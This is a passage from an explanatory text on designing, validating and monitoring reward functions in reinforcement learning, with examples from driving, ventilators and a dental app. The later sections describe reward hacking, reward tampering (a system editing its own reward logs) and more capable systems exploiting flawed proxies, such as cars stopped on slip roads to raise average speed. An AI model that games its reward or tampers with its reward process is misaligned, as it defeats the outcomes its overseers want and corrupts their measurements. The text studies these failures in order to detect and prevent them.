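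This argument is persuasive for systems that take over part of a profession. Medicine already has standards on consent and on how to treat patients who can't pay, and a dosing system shouldn't learn those from a survey of its users. Standards usually work well as constraints or as limits on which preferences count, but they rarely specify exactly how much pain relief is worth an hour of drowsiness. The system still needs a patient's answer to that, even if the patient has to work it out while answering.

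The methods also don't need people to have precise preferences about everything. Regan and Boutilier's planner found optimal policies while most of the rewards were still uncertain. A team could use the same approach when people's answers change with the wording of a question, by asking it in several ways and keeping every resulting reward in 𝓡. If one policy is best or nearly best under all of these rewards, the differences between the answers don't matter for this decision.

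If no policy does well under all the answers, elicitation alone can't settle the question. Minimax regret would still produce a compromise between equal rides and equal spending, but someone would first have to choose an exchange rate between losses measured in rides and losses measured in dollars.

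## Checking a reward function before and after deployment

A team needs to check whether its reward function ranks courses of events as the stakeholders would. The usual test is to train a system on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a good reward can fail the test because the learning algorithm never found a good policy, and that a bad reward can pass it. Suppose a clinic prefers drug A to drug B, and B to C, but its reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is in stock, the system prescribes A and seems to work perfectly. When A runs out, it prescribes C, although the clinic prefers B.

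Validating a reward function means testing the rankings it produces, separately from the algorithm that will maximize it. In this example, someone could calculate the scores of all three drugs and notice the mistake before the shortage. Many such checks need only arithmetic, so a team can do them before training anything.

### Eight checks for a driving reward

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars.

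| Check | What to look for | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a method instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Points for staying in the middle of the lane |
| Wrong preference order | Two courses of events that almost everyone would rank the other way round | A crash that scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | Accepting a crash every few kilometres |
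| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | Driving in circles to collect progress points again |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Late braking that frightens passengers |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome that counts twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial-and-error tuning | Changes that only help one algorithm to learn | Cutting the collision penalty until the car starts moving |
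| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | A paper that leaves out the discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

Most of the 19 papers came from leading robotics and machine learning venues. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, usually with their authors' help. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward. One reward penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight teams that explained how they designed their reward had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers described its task completely.

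To test the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. In the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, for example, each metre of progress earns 1 point, while collision damage subtracts at most 0.00002 points. A car that crashes halfway through a 1 km trip therefore earns about 500 points, and a parked car earns none.

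Other comparisons reveal less obvious faults. Suppose a reward measures the share of the route completed. One car service always drops passengers off halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, so they earn the same average reward. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, and most commuters probably would too.

A similar comparison can confirm a suspected loophole. The team takes a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour, changes only what is needed to remove it, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour, and a better learning algorithm would produce more of it.

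### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues use the continuity axiom. They look for the success rate p at which driving has the same expected score as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful trip +10 and a crash −90. Then 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), so p = 0.9. The reward favours driving whenever more than 90% of trips succeed. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

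km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

At a 90% success rate, there are nine complete trips and one half-finished trip for every crash. With 10 km trips, the reward's indifference point is therefore 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per crash. To raise it to 100,000 km per crash without changing the other two scores, the designers would need a crash penalty of almost 100,000 points.

The formula assumes that every trip has the same length and ends either in success or in a crash at the halfway point. Where the crash happens hardly matters here, because moving all the crashes to the start or the end of the trip would change the answer only to 90 or 100 km. Trip length matters much more. If the car earned the same 10 points for a 1 km trip, a crash every 9.5 km would be acceptable under this reward. The formula also treats all crashes as equally serious and ignores discounting. With discounting,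 the same scores could make a very different crash rate acceptable, because the crash comes earlier than the arrival.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards permits about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They got this rough estimate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, the estimated effect of alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves room for large errors. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The survey covers research, mostly tested in simulators, so it doesn't show how companies train the cars they put on public roads.

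With a high crash penalty, a car that drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then never improve. Some designers might defend a low penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues instead suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward still reflects how much risk is acceptable.

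They also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, which would make the acceptable risk easier to discuss. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to its passenger and death is the only possible harm, the benefits would equal the harm at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. That is far worse than the record of human drivers. The threshold is so lenient because the calculation compares driving with staying parked. Passing the risk check is therefore a minimum, and a company that wants to replace human drivers should also compare its cars with them.

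### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a measure of how closely a reward agrees with a stakeholder, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The stakeholder ranks several courses of events, or gambles between them, and the reward's scores produce a second ranking. The coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

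P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the stakeholder. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

In the paper's example, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A risky car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% has an expected score of 4. From best to worst, the reward ranks the four options as success, risky car, parked, crash. A sensible stakeholder would put the parked car above the risky one. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

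The only disagreement is about the dangerous case, but the coefficient gives it the same weight as a disagreement about two pleasant drives. A perfect score can also be misleading. If a crash scored −91, the risky car's expected score would be −0.1, and σ would rise to 1. The reward would still favour driving with a 9% chance of a crash, but σ would not reflect this because nobody had ranked a car with that risk. Calculating the indifference point would reveal the problem.

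*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, using the Hungry Thirsty game from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 sequences of events and chose between two reward functions. They chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their average rating of the mental workload was 3.2 on a seven-point scale without the coefficient and 2.0 with it.

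These are large improvements for such a small study, but the task was easier than real reward design. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so it had no uncertainty or contradictions. Participants also only had to choose between two finished reward functions. In the later Lunar Lander study, however, the same kind of score also helped people who set the weights themselves.

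In a game on a four-by-four grid, ranking 12 courses of events gave much the same coefficients as ranking 1,200. In a city, though, 12 drives could easily miss the situations where a reward goes wrong. The researchers recommend including courses of events that look clearly different from one another, such as those produced by systems partly trained on different rewards.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

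A team may want to compare two reward functions directly, for example a new version with one that a hospital has already approved. Subtracting one from the other is unreliable because two reward functions can have very different numbers and rank all policies the same way, or have almost the same numbers and rank them in opposite orders (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*). For example, if every reward is +0.01 or −0.01, switching the signs changes each one by only 0.02 but makes the worst policy the best.

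Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores differences in scale and in potential-based shaping. It has two steps:

1. For each move from state s to state s′ by action a, calculate C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Any potential-based shaping cancels out.
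2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two rewards' values of C over a sample of moves. The distance is D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. A small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If the system follows the best policy for reward B, its loss under reward A is at most

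16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of A's rewards. K is larger when the sample contains too few of the moves that the two best policies would make.

This guarantee can be very weak in practice. In a process with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, where every reward is +1 or −1, K can be as high as 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 if the sample covers all moves equally. The limit is then 80,000 × D. But no policy can lose more than 20 points, so the guarantee is useful only if D is below 0.00025. A larger distance may still be a good guide, and Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC predicted how well trained policies did, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as proof of safety.

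EPIC also needs rewards for moves that never happen, such as a patient ageing 40 years between two readings. Gleave and colleagues include these on purpose, because moves that are impossible in training may be possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a reward learned from data can be inaccurate for moves unlike those in its training data. This objection is convincing for a learned reward but matters less for a simple handwritten formula.

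The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues account for how the environment responds to actions. Suppose a drug works for half of all patients. One reward gives 10 points for each recovery, and another gives 5 points for each treatment. Both average 5 points per treatment, so they rank policies the same way and their STARC distance is zero. If the drug works for only 20% of patients at another hospital, the first reward averages 2 points there and the second still averages 5. A STARC distance therefore applies only to the environment it was calculated for, and the team needs a good model of that environment.

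In return, STARC provides stronger guarantees. A small distance limits the loss for any pair of policies, not just the two best ones, and a large distance means that a serious loss is possible. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither guarantee under their definition of loss.

Neither distance can show that a reward is right unless the team has a correct reward to compare it with. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and putting more trust in the largest group that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods use the same data. For example, rewards learned from records that omit side effects will probably all ignore side effects.

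### What past records can test

Hospitals often have years of records before they have a learning system. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) presents a method for finding which rewards such records can support. Its main example is deciding when to take intensive care patients off a ventilator. Patients who stay on it too long risk infection, and those who come off too early may need the breathing tube again. The reward has a weight for each of three penalties: more than 48 hours on the ventilator, having to go back on it, and abnormal vital signs while off it.

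A reward is admissible if the policy it produces meets two conditions. First, the policy must perform about as well as the doctors did, as measured by that reward. If it performs worse, the designer has probably left out something the doctors considered. Second, it must be possible to estimate the policy's performance from the records with high confidence. If the designer's reward weights fail either condition, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that meet both.

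The second condition depends on off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would. If the new policy removes the ventilator with probability 0.9 where doctors did so with probability 0.3, that decision multiplies the patient's weight by 3. Twenty such decisions multiply it by about 3.5 billion, so a few patients can determine the estimate.

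The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would provide the same information. For a reward that only penalized long ventilation, it was 2.0, although the test data contained 3,883 hospital admissions. With the adjusted weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, it rose to 13.3, which is still very little evidence for a new policy in intensive care.

Admissible rewards can also be wrong. When the researchers started with a reward that penalized only abnormal vital signs, the algorithm returned a weight of −0.06 on the penalty for going back on the ventilator. Taken literally, this gives the system a bonus for taking a patient off too early. The weight is small and comes from averaging approximate solutions, but any doctor who saw it would object.

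The requirement to resemble past practice can also preserve the faults of that practice. Prasad and colleagues say doctors tend to be cautious about taking patients off ventilators, which lengthens stays and raises costs. Most admissible rewards put a large weight on abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which encourages the same caution. The test can't distinguish a reward that overlooks a danger from one that would correct a bad habit.

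### Why off-policy evaluation cannot validate the reward

With a weighted reward like this one, a policy's value is

V = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃,

where each μ is the expected discounted total of one penalty and each w is its weight. The records contain information about the μs, but the ws are an input to the calculation.

Suppose the records suggest that an early-removal policy would lead to 60 hours on the ventilator per patient, with 12% of patients having to go back on it. A late-removal policy would lead to 80 hours and 7%. If returning one patient to the ventilator is as bad as h extra hours of ventilation, the costs are

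early: 60 + 0.12h
late: 80 + 0.07h

and they are equal at h = 400. Even perfect estimates of the hours and percentages can't tell the hospital whether h should be 300 or 500, and the two values lead to different policies.

If the hospital's doctors give answers ranging from 300 to 500, the team isn't ready to choose a policy. Zhao wants researchers to make sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. He argues that when a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, they have found a problem with how the reward is specified and haven't identified the best policy.

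Off-policy evaluation can still help expose a bad reward if analysts apply it to outcomes that the reward leaves out. For example, they could estimate whether a policy trained to shorten ventilation would also change the death rate. Prasad and colleagues' dataset was unsuitable for this because it included only patients the hospital had successfully discharged.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment can bias these estimates. Doctors may keep a patient on a ventilator because she looks exhausted, without writing that down. If such patients do badly, late removal will look more harmful than it is. Comparing several estimation methods is good practice, but Zhao warns that the methods can agree and still be wrong if they share a false assumption.

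### The evidence ladder

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao arranges these checks and others into six rungs. The higher rungs depend on the lower ones and don't replace them. The last column shows what each rung could involve for the ventilator policy.

| Rung | Question | Ventilator example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical decision faithfully? | Doctors and patients review the three penalties and look for missing ones |
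| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Analysts check how often doctors removed ventilators early from similar patients, and why |
| Estimation | Would the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy methods compare it with current practice and simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Analysts vary the weights and test different patient groups and staffing levels |
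| Prospective evaluation | Does the system help in real use? | The hospital runs it silently, then tests it in a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Staff track outcomes, overrides and changes in the data |

In a silent test, the system makes recommendations that clinicians don't see. This can uncover technical faults and strange recommendations without exposing patients to them, but it can't show whether clinicians would accept, change, delay or ignore the recommendations, so a trial has to evaluate the clinicians and the system together.

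A trial provides the most convincing evidence of these checks, but it tests the reward only if its main outcome is closer to the true objective than the reward is. If a trial of the ventilator policy measured only hours of ventilation, it could succeed while more patients died. The registered follow-up to Oralytics has a similar, milder weakness, because its main outcome is brushing habits rather than dental health.

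Zhao finds that most research in this field develops policies from past records, often from one or two intensive care databases. These studies can identify promising treatments and rule out policies the data can't support, so he doesn't consider them failures. But he thinks it is a mistake to describe a high estimated return as an improvement in care. He proposes that each study publish an evidence card that names the highest rung of evidence it reached and lists every part of the reward, the people who chose it, and the policies the team rejected.

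He also wants a system to act differently when the evidence is weak, for example by leaving the decision to a doctor or choosing from a shorter list of actions. This advice seems sound, but the ladder is one researcher's synthesis of the literature. He hasn't tested whether teams that follow it deploy safer systems, or how much evidence each rung should require.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring can show whether a system still works as its designers intended and whether its results are good, but these need separate checks. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Oralytics team dealt mainly with the first. It uses "algorithm fidelity" to mean an algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and keep the trial's data usable for research.

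Whenever the system made new decisions, the team gave each phone a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, so participants could continue to receive messages even if the learning system stopped working. The first day of the schedule used current data, and the next two weeks used the best available guesses. After that, the chance of a message was fixed at 50% for each decision. If any step in choosing messages failed, the whole schedule used the 50% chance.

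Automatic checks sorted faults into three levels:

- Red faults endanger participants' experience or the trial's data, for example by sending far too many messages. By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused none.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing. One occurred when new participants joined and the system exceeded its limit on data requests, so it received empty responses instead of app data. An automatic email alerted the engineers.
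- Green faults require a record so that researchers can allow for them later. In one case, another part of the system stopped waiting before the algorithm had finished and sent some participants a blank schedule.

The green label understates that last fault, because those participants had no scheduled messages until engineers fixed the problem the next business day. The label makes sense only as a description of the algorithm, which was working correctly.

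Most of these checks would pass even if the reward were wrong. A system can send the right number of messages and save all its data while improving brushing time without improving dental health. But two of the team's precautions make it easier to reassess the reward later. The team saved the raw sensor data behind each reward, so researchers can calculate what a different reward would have been. They also kept the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1, which prevents the extreme weights that make off-policy evaluation unreliable.

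Monitoring results also requires good measures. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement, which occurs when the automated system shuts off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that taking over often prevents a collision. A nervous safety driver will therefore make the car look worse by distance per disengagement but better by distance per collision. Reporting both measures is more informative than reporting either alone.

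The team also has to record why it chose the reward. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, which describe what a system optimizes, why, and how the team will evaluate it. The team updates the report as the system changes. A report helps outsiders find mistakes and contest decisions, though it can't make a reward correct. In the court-ride study, for example, the published penalty for unequal spending was almost seven times as high in one place as in another. A single maintained record of the value and its meaning would have made that discrepancy easier to catch.

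### Faults that nobody foresaw

A serious objection to all these checks is that they find only the faults someone thought to look for. The stakeholder can rank only the courses of events on the list, and an alarm for too many messages won't detect a message that frightens people. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, Alice forgot about lava when she wrote the reward, and she would probably forget it again when choosing test cases.

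The objection is correct, but the checks are still useful because many of the faults researchers have found were easy to foresee. For example, seven of nine published reward functions scored a crash higher than staying parked, a fault that an afternoon of arithmetic would have caught.

Some checks can also find faults that their users didn't expect. In the example of the three drugs, comparing the reward with the clinic's full ranking reveals the error even if nobody has considered a shortage. Moves chosen at random can include situations that no designer would have listed, and if two rewards differ on one of them, the team can ask a stakeholder which is right. Despite the weaknesses of the rollout method, training a system on the reward is also useful, because a good learning algorithm's search for high scores isn't limited by its designers' assumptions about how to get them. This training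 belongs in a simulator, where exploiting a loophole can't hurt anyone.

People who watch the system can notice problems that its automatic checks miss. Clinic staff discovered Oralytics' blank schedules because their dashboard showed that only a few participants had messages planned, and they didn't need to know the cause to see that something was wrong. This is a good reason to show staff a wide range of information, including outcomes that don't affect the reward, and to start with few participants and easily reversed actions.

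A harm that appears in neither the reward nor the data is much harder to find. Suppose live calls about maternal health cause arguments in families that share one phone. The mothers might still listen to more messages, which would improve the reward and every measure based on listening. The charity would learn of the harm only if a mother or health worker could report it, and someone would need the authority to change the reward or stop the calls.

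## What happens when a flawed objective is optimised

When a deployed system behaves badly, the reward function isn't always at fault. Five kinds of failure can look much the same from outside. The table illustrates them with invented examples about an app that sends people messages about brushing their teeth.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The specified reward ranks the wrong policies highest | The reward counts seconds of brushing, although the goal is healthy teeth |
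| Reward hacking | The system gains specified reward while the true objective falls or is not served | Its messages get people to brush their front teeth for longer |
| Side effect | The system damages something the reward leaves out, and gains nothing from the damage | Evening messages wake the children |
| Reward tampering | The system interferes with the process that produces the reward | It edits the log of brushing times |
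| Failure to learn | The system never finds the policy that the reward ranks highest | It settles on a mediocre message before trying the best one |

Misspecification is a flaw in the reward formula, and it can go unnoticed until a learning algorithm is good enough to exploit it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. Tampering still needs a different defence, because a better formula doesn't help if the system can overwrite the result. Engineers therefore have to prevent the system from altering logs and sensors.

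### The same behaviour for opposite reasons

A classroom exercise shows how easily people confuse a bad reward with bad learning. In *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a robot starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and is meant to reach the opposite corner, eight steps away, for 10 points. Every other step costs 0.1 points, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the run. Falling into one normally costs 10 points, but Jueng changed this to a gain of 5 points in one experiment and 20 in another. In both, the robot learned to go into a pit in all ten training runs, but only the 20-point reward made that the best choice. In the 5-point experiment, after discounting and step costs, a pit was worth about 4.0 points from the start and the far corner about 6.4, so the robot had failed to learn the better route.

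With discounting, walking to the goal is worth 6.38 points at the start. Walking to a pit is worth

0.95³ × 5 − 0.29 = 4.00 if the pit pays 5, and
0.95³ × 20 − 0.29 = 16.86 if it pays 20.

The best policy switches from the goal to the pit when the reward for the pit reaches about 7.77 points. At 5 points, the best policy is still to go to the goal, but the robot didn't learn it because every training episode ended in a nearby pit, so it never received the goal's reward. At 20 points, the robot went to the pit, which was the policy that maximised its reward.

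More exploration could fix the first robot, but it would only reinforce the second one's estimate that the pit is best. Jueng admits to initially mistaking the 5-point case for reward hacking, and recommends always comparing a system's behaviour with the best policy for its reward. That is easy with 25 squares but usually impossible in a hospital. A team can still use the reward to score both the behaviour it wanted and what the system did, much as it would to confirm a loophole. Here the wanted behaviour scores 6.38 and the system's scores 4.00, so the system has failed to learn. If the wanted behaviour had scored lower, the reward would be wrong.

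### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while writing about British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The usual summary of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018:

- Selection favours errors. The option with the highest score is usually both good and lucky.
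- The relationship fails at extremes. Two minutes of brushing are better than one, but twenty are not ten times better than two. Oralytics's three-minute cap guards against this.
- The proxy doesn't cause the outcome. Suppressing extra heartbeats did not save the lives of heart patients.
- Other people respond to the target. A clinic that earns money for low blood pressure readings can repeat each measurement until it gets one.

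The first mechanism operates even when nobody cheats and the proxy is reasonably good. Suppose a team compares policies by a score X = V + E, where V is a policy's true value and E is an independent error. Both have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On average, half of any high score is then real:

E[V | X] = X / 2.

In general, the real share is the variance of V divided by the variance of X. The table shows the average result of picking the policy with the highest score. In the last column, one policy in 1,000 also has a fault that inflates its score by a random amount between 100 and 1,000 points.

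| Policies compared | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When errors are normally distributed, half the apparent gain is not real, but searching more policies still improves the true value of the one selected. Searching more policies makes the result worse if the errors are rare faults. About ten of 10,000 policies are faulty, and the search selects the one with the largest fault. Its true value is no better than that of a policy picked at random.

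Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, searching hard enough for high proxy scores can remove the real gain entirely. A noisy proxy can therefore be safer than one that is nearly always accurate but occasionally wrong by a huge amount.

### Hackable rewards

Goodhart's law describes a tendency. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy could be free of it altogether. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

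J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true objective, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and makes the real result worse. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising the proxy reward never lowers the owner's total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more. A small change in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. One that counts the rooms equally is unhackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is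 then worth more than the other two rooms combined.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. When the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy counts them equally, a robot that always cleans only the bedroom earns 1 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen on nine days out of ten, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns on average 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second earns more true reward.

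Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all policies are allowed, including random ones, this is true only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If neither condition holds, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and because policies can vary continuously, some policy makes that change. The result also holds among policies that are close to the best on the proxy, because they can still vary in every direction.

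With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies differ only in whether they phone a patient on 0%, 50% or 100% of days, with no other consequences. Any reward then rises, falls or stays constant as calls become more frequent, so two non-constant rewards must rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order.

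The theorem doesn't guarantee that the proxy a designer has in mind will be one of the safe ones. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states, two actions and four non-random policies. For each possible ranking of the four policies, a simpler reward could treat only one particular pair as equal without becoming constant. The ranking determined which pair, so a designer who wanted to ignore a different distinction could not do so safely.

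By this definition, the reward with Jueng's 5-point pit is also hackable. Walking back and forth forever is worth −2 points under both the original and the edited reward. Going into a pit is worth about −8.9 under the original and +4.0 under the edited one, so a robot that switches from wandering to the pit gains specified reward but does worse at the real task. Jueng's view that this is not reward hacking is right only if the term is reserved for rewards whose best policy is bad. Skalse and colleagues deliberately include suboptimal policies in their definition, because real algorithms often end up with one.

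Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about policies that training would never reach. In their example, a policy that solves climate change would have a poor dishwashing score and enormous true value, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a reward repaired with their method is unhackable if the only candidates are the best policy for that reward and a trusted reference policy. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues rules out a blanket guarantee from the reward function alone, but it does not establish how much harm a particular proxy will do.

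Even with a correct reward, a system can go wrong if it learns in a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to simulators, calling one exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or scores them all the same. Unlike with rewards, there is no general guarantee of avoiding it even for finite sets. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size, which favours keeping simulated plans short.

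### Attributes the reward leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a narrower case in 2020, in which the proxy includes only some of the attributes people care about. They proved that optimising such a proxy can make the true value arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues note that the result assumes decreasing marginal utility (each additional unit is worth less than the last) and increasing opportunity cost (each further gain requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere).

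For example, suppose nurses on a hospital ward have 100 hours a day to divide among wound care, medication and conversation with patients. The true value of their work is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each task, so each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before. The specified reward leaves out conversation.

| Stage | Wound care | Medication | Conversation | Specified reward | True value |
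|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 70 hours unused | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| All unused hours assigned | 45 | 45 | 10 | 7.61 | 9.92 |
| Most conversation cut | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Nearly all conversation cut | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0.1 | 7.82 | 5.52 |

At first, the system uses idle time, which raises both the reward and the true value. Once the idle hours are gone, it can raise the reward only by taking hours from conversation. The last two stages raise the reward by 0.21 and lower the true value by 4.40. As conversation approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

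Skalse and colleagues show that some harmful change exists in almost any environment, but not how bad it is or whether training will produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can lead to severe harm, but only where the attributes compete for the same resources. If the nurses in this ward talked to patients while dressing their wounds, leaving conversation out of the reward would do much less damage.

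### More capable systems

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether better learners do more damage when trained on a flawed reward. They trained systems on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

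| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Lockdowns | Too little weight on health | No | No |
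| Lockdowns | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is training automated cars to maximise average speed. Cars controlled by small neural networks merged onto a motorway, which briefly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. Suppose 21 cars would all travel at 20 metres per second if one of them merged, but the other 20 could travel at 22 if it stayed on the slip road. Stopping that car raises the average speed to about 21 metres per second, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

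Sudden shifts like this one are the most worrying result for anyone monitoring a system. The true reward held up over a range of network sizes, then dropped sharply as the behaviour changed, so a team extrapolating from the smaller networks would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most cases, even when reward hacking occurred.

The true reward also depended on training time, how finely the system could control its actions, and how much information it had. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving automated cars finer control of their acceleration left the proxy about the same but reduced the true reward. In the lockdown task, the true reward fell slightly when more testing gave the system better information about infections. Flaws in both the simulator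 and the reward let some Riverraid systems earn a high reward for surviving without shooting, by using a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level while the game carried on.

Two of the five failures depend on what the researchers chose to call the true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true objective was to minimise cost. At the paper's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 extra units. A patient who can't afford the insulin may agree that the larger network did worse, but many doctors would say it did better. In the lockdown task, early restrictions similarly count as a failure because they are unpopular, although they kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. The three traffic failures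 are more convincing because almost nobody would defend the behaviour.

Later work supports the warning about over-optimisation, but not a simple rule that larger models make it worse. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models on a learned reward model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judges. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, its score from the stand-in rose and then fell. Over-optimisation was less severe when the learned reward model was larger. Larger language models gained less from the training, but they did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. Extra capability seems to do harm when it makes an exploit possible, as it did in the slip-road example.

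### Engagement on Twitter

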